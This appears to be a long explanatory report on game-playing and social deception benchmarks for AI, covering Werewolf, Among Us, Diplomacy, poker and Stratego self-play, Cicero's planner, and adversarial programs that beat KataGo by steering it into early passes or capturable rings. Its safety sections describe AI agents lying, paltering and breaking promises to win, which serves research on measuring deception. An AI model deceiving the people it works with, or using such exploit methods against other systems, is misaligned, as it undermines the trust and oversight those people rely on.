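# Game-Playing and Social Deception Benchmarks for AI Systems

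## The games and the basic ideas

A benchmark is a standard test whose scores let researchers compare AI systems. In a game-playing benchmark, a system plays a game against other AI systems or people, and researchers record how often it wins and what it does during play. Social deception benchmarks use games in which players keep secrets, bargain and mislead one another, such as poker, Stratego, Diplomacy, Werewolf, Among Us and Blood on the Clocktower. Since about 2022, researchers have used such games both to train AI systems and to observe what they do when deceiving somebody would help them win.

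### Three games

Werewolf is a party game that Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student in Moscow, invented in 1986 under the name Mafia. The werewolves are a secret minority who know one another, while the villagers know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves agree on a player to kill, and each day the survivors talk and then vote one player out. The villagers win when no werewolf is left, and the werewolves win when they equal the villagers in number. Most versions add players with special powers. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu et al., 2024) uses a seven-player version with two werewolves, three plain villagers, a seer and a doctor. Each night the seer learns whether one chosen player is a werewolf, and the doctor chooses one player to protect from the werewolves' attack.

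Among Us, a video game (Innersloth, 2018), moves the same conflict to a spaceship. Crewmates walk from room to room finishing small repair tasks, while one or more impostors try to kill them unseen. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) describes a text version that keeps the main rules. An impostor can kill a crewmate in the same room and can escape through vents that crewmates cannot use. Any player can start a meeting by reporting a body they find or by calling one from the cafeteria. Players discuss, then vote in private. The player with the most votes is ejected, and everyone learns whether that player was an impostor. A tie ejects nobody. The crew wins by finishing every task or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win when they equal the remaining crewmates in number. The important difference from Werewolf is that players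 move around and can see what others do, so a witness can contradict a false alibi.

These games are called hidden-role games or social deduction games. Each has its own vocabulary, so in this report "the impostor side" means the secret minority and "the majority side" means everyone else.

Diplomacy, Allan Calhamer's board game on sale since 1959, has no secret roles. Seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War and fight over 34 supply centers, each of which supports one army or fleet. A player wins by controlling 18 of them. Before every move the players negotiate, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. There are no dice, and every unit has the same strength, so an attack on a defended province succeeds only if more units support it than support the defender. A player who is short of units needs a neighbor's support, but the rules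 don't require the neighbor to keep a promise. Researchers distinguish full-press Diplomacy, in which players exchange free-form private messages, from no-press Diplomacy, in which they exchange none.

### A night and a day in Werewolf

In an example game of Werewolf with seven players, Ben and Emma are the werewolves, Chloe is the seer, Dev is the doctor, and Ana, Farid and Grace have no powers. On the first night, Ben and Emma agree to kill Ana. Chloe checks Ben and learns that he is a werewolf. Dev, who doesn't know anyone else's role, protects Grace. In the morning, the moderator announces that Ana is dead, and the six remaining players start to talk.

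The werewolves can win only if the other players believe something false. If everyone told the truth, Ben and Emma would have to admit that they are werewolves, and the others would vote them out one after the other. Keeping quiet would hardly be better, because if four players named a harmless role and two declined to, the others could tell that those two were the werewolves.

When Chloe announces that she is the seer and that Ben is a werewolf, Ben replies that *he* is the seer, that he checked Chloe, and that she is the werewolf. Both stories fit everything Farid and Grace have seen, but the game has only one seer, so they know that at least one of the two is lying. To decide whom to believe, they have to compare how the players have behaved. Ben made his claim only after Chloe accused him. Emma may have defended him a little too quickly, or may have kept a careful distance. Telling the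 truth has also put Chloe in danger, because the werewolves now know to kill her tonight. Villagers therefore have their own reasons to hold back the truth, which helps the werewolves because an evasive answer does not prove guilt.

Unless Dev blocks an attack, the villagers must vote out a werewolf in each of the next two votes to win. If Farid and Grace believe Ben, Chloe is voted out four to two, and one more successful kill leaves two werewolves and two villagers, which ends the game. If they believe Chloe, Ben is voted out, Emma kills again that night, and the three remaining villagers must find her the next day. If each vote eliminated a living player at random, the villagers would win one game in twelve (one chance in three, then one in four).

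In 2006, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel proved that with perfect players and no seer, the number of werewolves needed for an even game is proportional only to the square root of the number of players. In their simulation, 50 werewolves among 10,000 players won almost half the time. With a seer, the werewolves must make up a fixed share of the group to keep the game even. Win rates from these games are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which roles were included.

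### Terms from game theory

Hidden information means facts about the game that some players know and others do not. Chess has none. In poker, the hidden information is the players' private cards, and in Werewolf it is the roles and the seer's results. In Diplomacy, everyone can see the whole board, but players cannot read the messages their rivals send each other.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Two-player poker is an example, and so is Werewolf if each team counts as a single side. In a general-sum game, gains and losses need not cancel, so both sides can gain or both can lose, as when a buyer and a seller fail to agree on a price that would have suited them both. Diplomacy has elements of both. Once players have taken the neutral centers, every further gain is another player's loss, but any two players can still profit together at the expense of a third, which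 gives them a reason to negotiate.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option with probability one third. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, every option wins as often as it loses against this strategy and averages zero, so neither player gains by switching. If one player instead plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, for an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 point per round. That quarter point is the exploitability of the first player's strategy, which is how much more the best possible opponent would win against it than against equilibrium play.

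Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors and asked it to reason about the equilibrium before each choice. It correctly concluded every time that it should choose at random, but it still chose rock too often. A model can evidently describe good play without being able to produce it, which is one reason to have models play games rather than answer questions about them.

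In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average, unless the rules favor the opponent's position. This guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players. A Diplomacy player can follow an equilibrium strategy faithfully and still lose when two neighbors agree to attack together. In such games there may be no single right way to play, and a strategy's results depend heavily on who the other players are.

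Self-play is training in which an agent improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. A language model agent is a language model that receives the state of an environment and chooses actions and messages in it. A language model handles text and a game engine handles moves, so a program called a harness connects them. The harness describes the game to the model, collects its moves and messages, and enforces the rules. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), for example, the harness turns the map into text, lists every legal order and passes messages between players. If a model returns an illegal order, the harness prompts the model again, and if the order is still illegal, the unit stays where it is.

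### Bluff, lie, palter and mistake

Results from these games are easy to misread unless one keeps apart four things, and Among Us has an example of each.

An impostor cannot do tasks but can stand at a control panel and pretend to do one. This is a bluff, a misleading move that the rules allow and every player knows to expect.

In an example from Milkowski and Weninger, the impostor lies at the meeting after a killing in Electrical by saying, "I was in Medbay the whole time." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Under this definition, the other person does not have to believe the statement, and the statement does not have to be false. A speaker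 who says something he believes is untrue has still lied if it turns out to be true.

Suppose instead that the impostor kills in Electrical, walks to Medbay, and says after the report, "I was in Medbay when the report came in." The statement is true, but the impostor says it so that the crew will infer something false. Philosophers call this kind of deception without lying a palter, and a judge who only checks whether statements are false will miss it.

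Finally, a crewmate mixes up two players and says that Red was in Storage just before the report, when it was Orange. Her statement is false, but she believes it, so she has neither lied nor deceived anyone on purpose. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if it says only, or almost only, what is true. The confused crewmate is honest but not truthful. A language model that loses track of a long game can make the same mistake, and a careless evaluator would count it as a lie.

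Whether the impostor's alibi counts as a lie, given that everyone agreed to play, depends on the definition of lying. Ekman, a psychologist who studied lying, did not count a bluff in poker as a lie, because players know from the rules to expect deception. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, says much the same of two hardened negotiators who misstate their best price, since neither vouches for the truth of what he says and each knows that the other knows this. By that reasoning, an impostor could hardly lie. On the traditional definition, the alibi is clearly a lie, because the impostor wants the crew to believe it.

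The traditional definition is better for measurement because it depends on what the speaker believed and was trying to do, regardless of whether the rules allowed it. Permission to deceive has limits even in a card game. *Honour Among Thieves*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a poker hand in which one player's lie to another broke no formal rule but was still, in the article's view, unacceptable. *The Moral Poker Face*, an essay on the ethics of bluffing, notes that everyone at the table knows bluffing is part of the game, a shared understanding that is missing in everyday life.

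These ideas are also hard to apply to an AI system, because the definition of a lie mentions belief and intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) acknowledges that it is controversial whether today's systems have either, and adopts a definition of deception that does not strictly require a goal of producing false beliefs. In a game, researchers can instead compare a player's statement with what the player was in a position to know, because the harness records everything it showed the player.

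### From silent games to talking ones

For decades the famous results in game AI came from games without conversation. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016. Poker added hidden cards. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals and finished 1,766,250 chips ahead. To cancel out luck, the organizers dealt the same cards at a second table with the sides reversed. As Carnegie Mellon University noted when it announced Pluribus in 2019, all these contests were between two parties. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that Pluribus learned the six-player game by playing against five copies of itself. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute and cost about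 $144. Facebook AI, a partner in the project, acknowledged that the method isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with more than two players, and aimed instead to beat elite professionals over the long run. Pluribus did so, bluffing through its bets without having to talk to the other players.

Programs for hidden-role games had also used little natural language. According to Xu and colleagues, early Werewolf programs exchanged messages in a fixed code, and DeepRole, a 2019 program for the related game Avalon, played without any communication. In November 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which negotiated with people in ordinary English and played Diplomacy at a human level. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later attributed Cicero's success to strategy rather than persuasion.

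Cicero was built and trained for one game. Within a year, researchers were giving general language models the rules of such games and letting them play. *Lies We Can See* (2026) lists the test games that followed, including Hoodwinked (2023), a text game of murder and accusation; AmongAgents (2024), a text simulator of Among Us; and the paper's own MineAmongUs, in which agents move through a three-dimensional world and can deceive through actions as well as words. By 2025, a harness by Duffy and colleagues let unmodified models play complete games of full-press Diplomacy, even a fairly small one with 24 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), at about a dollar a game.

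### Training agents and measuring them

Researchers use these games for two purposes, one of which is training. A game provides opponents and a clear result, so an agent can play repeatedly and learn from winning and losing. Xu and colleagues trained a Werewolf agent this way. A language model proposed several things to say or do, and a smaller network learned which to choose by playing against a varied population of agents.

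The other use is measurement, where the researcher observes the model without changing it. Milkowski and Weninger had copies of one language model, Llama 3.2, play 1,100 games of Among Us against each other, then studied what the players said in the game's meetings.

AI safety researchers are interested in these games mostly as a way to measure deception. They worry that an AI agent whose goals differ from those of its users might withhold, invent or distort information to achieve them. This is hard to study outside a game, since an observer often cannot establish what the system knew or whether it had anything to gain from a false answer. In a hidden-role game, the researcher knows who the impostor is, what each player saw and who benefits from a false belief. The researcher can also give the model a goal and let it decide whether to deceive. Diplomacy permits a related check, because researchers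 can compare what a player promises in its messages with the orders it submits. Duffy and colleagues treat the game as an alignment problem (a problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend) and use it to study how a model reconciles its stated intentions with conflicting incentives.

The same records can be used to test lie detectors. *Telling FIBS* (2026) collects 6,464 statements from Among Us meetings and labels each with the speaker's side and a language model's judgment of whether the statement was a lie, given what the speaker knew. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers created a quarter of the collection by instructing models playing crewmates to assert a particular falsehood. Without those cases, almost every liar in the data would have been an impostor, and a detector could have scored well by recognizing impostors rather than lies.

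## Self-play in games with hidden information

An agent can learn to bluff by playing against itself enough times, without examples of bluffing or instructions to deceive, if the game is one in which honest play loses to a good opponent. The smallest standard example is a three-card poker game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950.

### Why bluffing pays in Kuhn poker

The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks, which means betting nothing, or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding one chip, in which case the higher card wins. After a check, the second player can also check or bet. If both players check, the higher card wins. If the second player bets, the first player must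 fold or call.

If the first player bets only with the king, an opponent with the queen will fold to every bet, so the king never wins more than the ante. Suppose instead that the first player bets the jack with probability *a* and the king with probability 3*a*. An opponent with the queen knows that the first player is equally likely to hold the jack or the king, so a bet is a bluff with probability *a*/(*a* + 3*a*) = 1/4. The pot holds three chips after the bet. Calling wins them one time in four and loses one chip three times in four, for an average of 3/4 − 3/4 = 0, the same as folding. The opponent therefore cannot gain by calling more or less often. If the first player bet the jack as often as the king, half of all bets would be bluffs, and each call with the queen would gain one chip on average.

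The same arithmetic determines how often the opponent should call. A first player who checks the jack loses the ante. Compared with checking, a bluff gains two chips if the opponent folds and loses one more if the opponent calls. The opponent always calls with the king. If it also calls with the queen one time in three, it folds to a third of all bluffs, and a bluff gains an average of 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0 chips.

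In equilibrium *a* can be anything from 0 to 1/3, so the first player can choose never to bet. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which includes betting the jack a third of the time after a check. Bluffing in this game therefore requires no theory of the opponent's mind, because the sizes of the pot and the bet determine how often a good player bluffs.

### Regret matching and what self-play guarantees

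Regret matching is a simple rule for finding such frequencies through practice. After each round, the player works out how much more or less each possible action would have earned than the one it played, given what the opponent did. An action's regret is the running total of these differences. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, leaving out actions whose regret is zero or negative. If no action has positive regret, it chooses each action with equal probability. For example, a player who opens rock-paper-scissors with rock and loses to paper scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so their regrets are 1 and 2, and in the next round the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with 2/3.

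A poker hand contains several decisions, so an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization applies the rule separately in every situation a player can recognize, such as "I hold the jack and must act first." If the opposing copy folds the queen too often, betting the jack would have earned more than checking it, so the regret for not betting rises and bluffs become more frequent. Calling with the queen then becomes profitable, and as calls increase, bluffing earns less and becomes rarer again. The two copies can repeat this cycle indefinitely, but the average of their strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

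Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) give the guarantee behind this in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. After T rounds, a player's total regret, measured against the best single action in hindsight, is at most *k*√T for some constant *k*. The average regret per round is then at most *k*/√T, which shrinks toward zero as T grows.

Low average regret brings the two players' average strategies close to equilibrium. Suppose the first player has earned an average of *u* per round, so the second has earned −*u*, and neither player's average regret exceeds a small number ε. Then no single action would have earned the first player more than *u* + ε against the second player's average strategy. Likewise, no single action would have earned the second player more than −*u* + ε against the first player's average strategy, so that strategy guarantees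 the first player at least *u* − ε. These two bounds on the first player's earnings differ by only 2ε, and the gap closes as play continues. The argument depends on one player's gain being the other's loss.

In January 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta essentially solved two-player limit hold'em (poker with fixed bet sizes) with a variant of this algorithm. The best possible opponent could win only 0.000986 big blinds per game from their program (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). But the method stores numbers for every situation in the game, and the largest game it had handled had about 10<sup>14</sup> situations, according to Perolat and colleagues. Stratego is more than a hundred orders of magnitude larger.

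### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on one side of a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the enemy's flag. Players take turns moving one piece. Until a piece has fought, the opponent can see where it stands but not what it is. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one leaves the board. The exception is the spy, a weak piece that captures the 10, the strongest piece, if the spy attacks first. There are more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways to arrange the pieces, whereas a player in Texas hold'em can be dealt only 1,326 different starting hands.

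DeepMind's program DeepNash chose moves with a neural network that takes in its own pieces, everything known about the opponent's pieces and the last 40 moves, and gives a probability for each legal move. Such a rule for choosing moves is called a policy. DeepNash learned from scratch by self-play, without human games and without searching ahead. The difficulty was the circling described above. A program that keeps a table can average its strategies over all of training, but averaging neural networks takes a lot of memory or introduces errors. DeepMind's researchers altered the game so that the current policy would settle down without averaging. Perolat and colleagues illustrate their method with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match and the second if they differ. In equilibrium both show heads half the time.

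The method begins with a reference policy, which can be any policy that gives every action some probability. It then reduces the player's reward for an action by η × log(π/ρ), where π is the probability the current policy gives the action, ρ is the probability the reference gives it, and η sets the strength of the penalty. This lowers the reward for an action the player chooses more often than the reference does and raises it for one chosen less often. The opponent's reward changes by the same amount in the other direction, so the game stays zero-sum.

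The players then learn in this altered game. An action becomes more likely if its reward is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference. In the original game, this rule would make the policies circle the equilibrium, but in the altered game they converge exponentially to a single resting point. In an example from Perolat and colleagues, the initial reference has both players show heads 99.9% of the time, and η is 0.2. The first player settles at 89.6% heads and the second at 26.3%. Neither is close to one half, because the reference still pulls both players toward heads.

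This resting point replaces the reference, and the players learn again. The same formula gives about 47% and 39% after the second pass, and 48% and 50% after the third. The sequence provably converges to the equilibrium of the original game. The penalty falls to zero as it converges, because when a policy matches its reference, π/ρ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A larger η makes each pass quicker and more stable but keeps the players closer to the reference, so more passes may be needed.

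The proof covers small games with exact updates. In Stratego, a network can only approximate each step, and DeepMind moved to the next reference policy after a fixed number of learning steps. The network also gave every legal move at least a little probability, even terrible ones, so the researchers trimmed very unlikely moves during training and filtered out obvious mistakes during play. Nobody can compute the best possible reply to a Stratego policy, so researchers have to use DeepNash's matches to judge how close it came to equilibrium.

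DeepNash won between 97.1% and 100% of its games against eight existing Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, an online games site, and won 42, placing third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. It bluffed in one game by chasing an opponent's 8 with an unidentified scout, a piece of rank 2, as a player would with a 10. The opponent brought up the spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost it to the scout. In another game DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but most of the opponent's strong pieces had been revealed and none of its own had. Its network estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won.

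*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2025) later made the Gravon result look less impressive. It reports that most serious players had already left the site, whose final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents didn't know that they were facing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit again in the next game. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it won. It is fair to call its play expert-level, but it was not superhuman.

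### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues' Stratego program, Ataraxos, does appear to be superhuman. It too learns by self-play with a penalty for departing from a reference. DeepNash kept the strength of the penalty fixed and replaced the reference. In Ataraxos, the reference for moves is always a random choice among movable pieces and their legal moves, and the penalty weakens during training. The learning steps shrink too, so the program changes quickly at first and more slowly later. When the researchers weakened the penalty too slowly, the program stayed mediocre. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved rapidly but then lost its randomness, after which it learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

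Ataraxos also searches ahead, which DeepNash's designers had considered impractical with so much hidden information. A second network, trained on the program's own games, predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses that network to sample many plausible sets of identities, then plays each candidate move forward up to 40 moves, with its own policy choosing for both sides. It averages the results and takes one more learning step for that decision alone.

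Search raised the program's Elo rating, a measure in which the difference between two players' scores predicts who wins, from 2095 to 2218. When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the searched move close to the original policy, the rating fell to 1733, far below its rating without search. Without the penalty, the search exploited quirks in its own simulated opponent that other opponents did not share.

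| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 chips for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Main result against people | 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer |

The figures come from Sokota and colleagues, and those for DeepNash's training time rest on the recollection of one of its developers.

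Niemeijer has won four world championships and has ranked first for more than 600 weeks. His match against Ataraxos avoided most of the problems of the Gravon test. It lasted 20 games over three weeks, so he had time to prepare, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos later won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 World Championship. In Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, it won all four 50-game series it played against three of the four top-ranked players. Observers noticed that it used some familiar bluffs less often than humans do, and used others that humans consider far too risky. Ataraxos has never played DeepNash because, DeepMind told the researchers, DeepNash's code no longer runs.

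Simpler methods are enough for some games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game with hidden information by ordinary self-play, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It may still have weaknesses that an opponent could exploit.

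### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The clearest evidence of that difference comes from Go. Go has no hidden information, but it is a two-player zero-sum game, and its best programs became far better than any human through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not read or change the network's internal numbers.

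Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. They then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule added, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

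The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. But one of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two of their own. For one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program on a transformer, the type of network used in language models, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small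 areas of the board. The table shows the attackers' results. Search is measured in visits, the number of positions the defending program examines before each move.

| Program under attack | Defense | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
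| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | the same, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | repeated attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New transformer program | different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. More search helps the defender but doesn't solve the problem, since ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI. The defenses also increased the compute needed for new attacks. A new adversary trained with less than 5% of the nine-round program's training compute beat that program in 81% of games at 512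 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096 visits.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings of stones are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets too little practice with them, and what it learns about ordinary fights between groups does not carry over. The guarantee for self-play assumes that a player eventually learns the value of every option in every situation, but a neural network trained on a finite number of games learns mainly about the positions its own style of play produces.

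The problem remained unsolved in the most recent of these tests, which used the May 2024 network. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed transformer layers into a conventional network and cut an adversary program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. This improvement may not hold against new attacks, since Tseng and colleagues' defenses also withstood known attacks but failed against newly trained ones. KataGo added support for transformers in 2026.

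In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha). In the deciding game, he protected his initial lead with quiet play and did not need a trick.

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest that methods designed to approach an equilibrium, such as DeepNash's, might produce agents that are harder to exploit than KataGo. Ataraxos's match against Niemeijer doesn't settle this, because he had 20 games to look for weaknesses, whereas the adversary that beat KataGo trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor. Anyone who claims that an agent is hard to exploit should train an opponent to exploit it and report that opponent's win rate, which gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

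### More than two players

A three-player version of Kuhn poker, with a fourth card, shows one reason the guarantee does not extend beyond two players. In a known family of equilibria for this game, the second player can change strategy to shift winnings between the first and third players without reducing its own. All three are still playing an equilibrium, but the first player's result depends on a choice the second player has no reason to make either way.

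Shared interests cause a further problem. In Diplomacy, for example, two players might be able to take a province from a third only if both attack from the north or both attack from the south. Always attacking from the north and always attacking from the south are both equilibria, so one self-play run may settle on north and another on south. Agents from these two runs would always fail together, even though each always succeeds with a copy of itself. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where a strategy from one equilibrium is equally safe against a strategy from another.

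*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) shows a strength and a weakness of self-play through DORA, an agent trained without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA decisively beat top human players. In the full seven-player game, its results in cross-play (games that include agents other than its own copies) depended on how many copies of it were playing. Six copies of DORA overwhelmingly beat one copy of another program, but one DORA among six copies of another program did slightly worse than earlier agents that had learned from human games and also used search. DORA had become very good at a style of Diplomacy that only its copies played. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) states more bluntly that DORA plays poorly with agents other than itself.

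Testing DORA in only one of these two arrangements would have given the wrong impression of it. The same caution applies to Ataraxos's record scores in Hanabi, a card game in which all players work together. Every player was a version of Ataraxos, so the scores show only how well it cooperates with itself, not with unfamiliar partners.

Training on human games can solve this problem. In the DORA experiments, an agent that first learned to imitate people and then improved through self-play clearly beat earlier programs in both arrangements. Later Diplomacy agents, including Cicero, kept human play as a reference during training, with a penalty for departing from it. DeepNash uses a similar penalty but repeatedly replaces its reference so that the reference's influence disappears, while a Diplomacy agent has to stay close to human play because it needs people to cooperate with it.

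## Cicero and negotiation with people in Diplomacy

In Meta's Cicero, a planning program predicts the other players' moves and chooses Cicero's own. A language model writes the messages, and the planner supplies the moves each one should be about. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) call these messages largely honest. Whether that is true depends on how the planner controls the language model.

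### Imitating human messages

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters and first learned from text on the internet. Meta then trained it on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net. It learned to use the board, recent orders, the conversation so far and the writer's skill rating to predict the next message. During play, Meta always set the rating to the highest of five levels so that the model would imitate the better players.

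A model trained only to imitate Diplomacy players can sound like one, but it often gets the state of the game wrong. Two expert players on Meta's team rated messages written for 126 positions, without knowing which version of the model had written them. The share of messages that fitted the state of the game was 62% when the model saw only the conversation, 84% when it also saw the board, and 87% when it saw Cicero's planned moves as well. Adding the planned moves had a larger effect on the share of messages that fitted the plan, which rose from 83% to 93%.

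### Predicting and planning

Cicero predicts what the other players will do by starting from an imitation model, a network that estimates which orders a human would give based on the board and the conversation. Used alone, this model is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the model assigns a 94% probability to England shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England never agreed to this, but the model now assigns 85% to Belgium. People usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model has learned to predict the move from the thanks, even though the agreement causes both.

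Cicero's planner corrects for this by assuming that players also want to do well. It treats each turn as a small game in which every player wants a high expected score but also stays close to what a human would do. Each player maximizes the expected value of its policy minus λ times a penalty like DeepNash's, the average of log(π/τ), where π is the player's probability for an action and τ is the imitation model's. The best policy then follows a short rule:

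π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here Q(a) is the expected value of action *a* against the moves the planner currently predicts for everyone else.

Suppose the imitation model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their values are 0 and 1, and λ is 0.5. The first action gets a weight of 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9, and the second gets 0.1 × exp(2) ≈ 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 55% and 45%. The planner assigns the better action a much higher probability than the imitation model does, but the first action is still slightly more likely. With λ at 5, the better action would get only 12%, and with λ at 0.1 it would get more than 99.9%.

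The rule follows because Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be equal for all actions at the best policy. If it were higher for one action than for another, the player could gain by moving a little probability from the second to the first. In the example, it is about 0.25 for both actions.

Each player's values depend on what the others do, so the planner repeats the calculation and averages each new policy with the earlier ones. This procedure, called piKL, provably converges to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. Because it is uncertain how closely a given opponent follows human habits, Cicero draws λ at random from a range in each repetition.

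Diplomacy conversations are private, which complicates predicting the other players' actions. If Cicero, playing Italy, discusses a move with Austria, France cannot react to a deal it has not heard about. Cicero therefore runs the planner separately with each of the six other players, using only its conversation with that player. It then combines the six predictions and chooses the action that does best against them, with a small bonus for actions a human would likely take after the same conversation.

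Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect in a position where Cicero, as France, has offered to end a fight with England. If England agrees to withdraw its fleet, Cicero predicts a withdrawal with 85% probability and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and attacks first. If England agrees only on condition that France also vacate Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies there, because leaving would make it too vulnerable. Cicero uses the value of each move to infer when a player has reason to break a promise, and never explicitly judges whether a message is a lie.

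The values come from a network that Meta trained by self-play without messages, under the same pull toward human play.

Diplodocus, which plays no-press Diplomacy, used a method closely related to Cicero's. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

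### From planned moves to messages

Before writing to a player, Cicero gives the language model an intent, which consists of Cicero's own planned orders and a set of orders for the recipient. Cicero chooses the recipient's orders by picking the set that is best for itself from those that the recipient might plausibly play and a human might plausibly propose. For example, if the intent has Italy moving into Bulgaria with Austria's support, the model might write to Austria, "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Cicero recalculates its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

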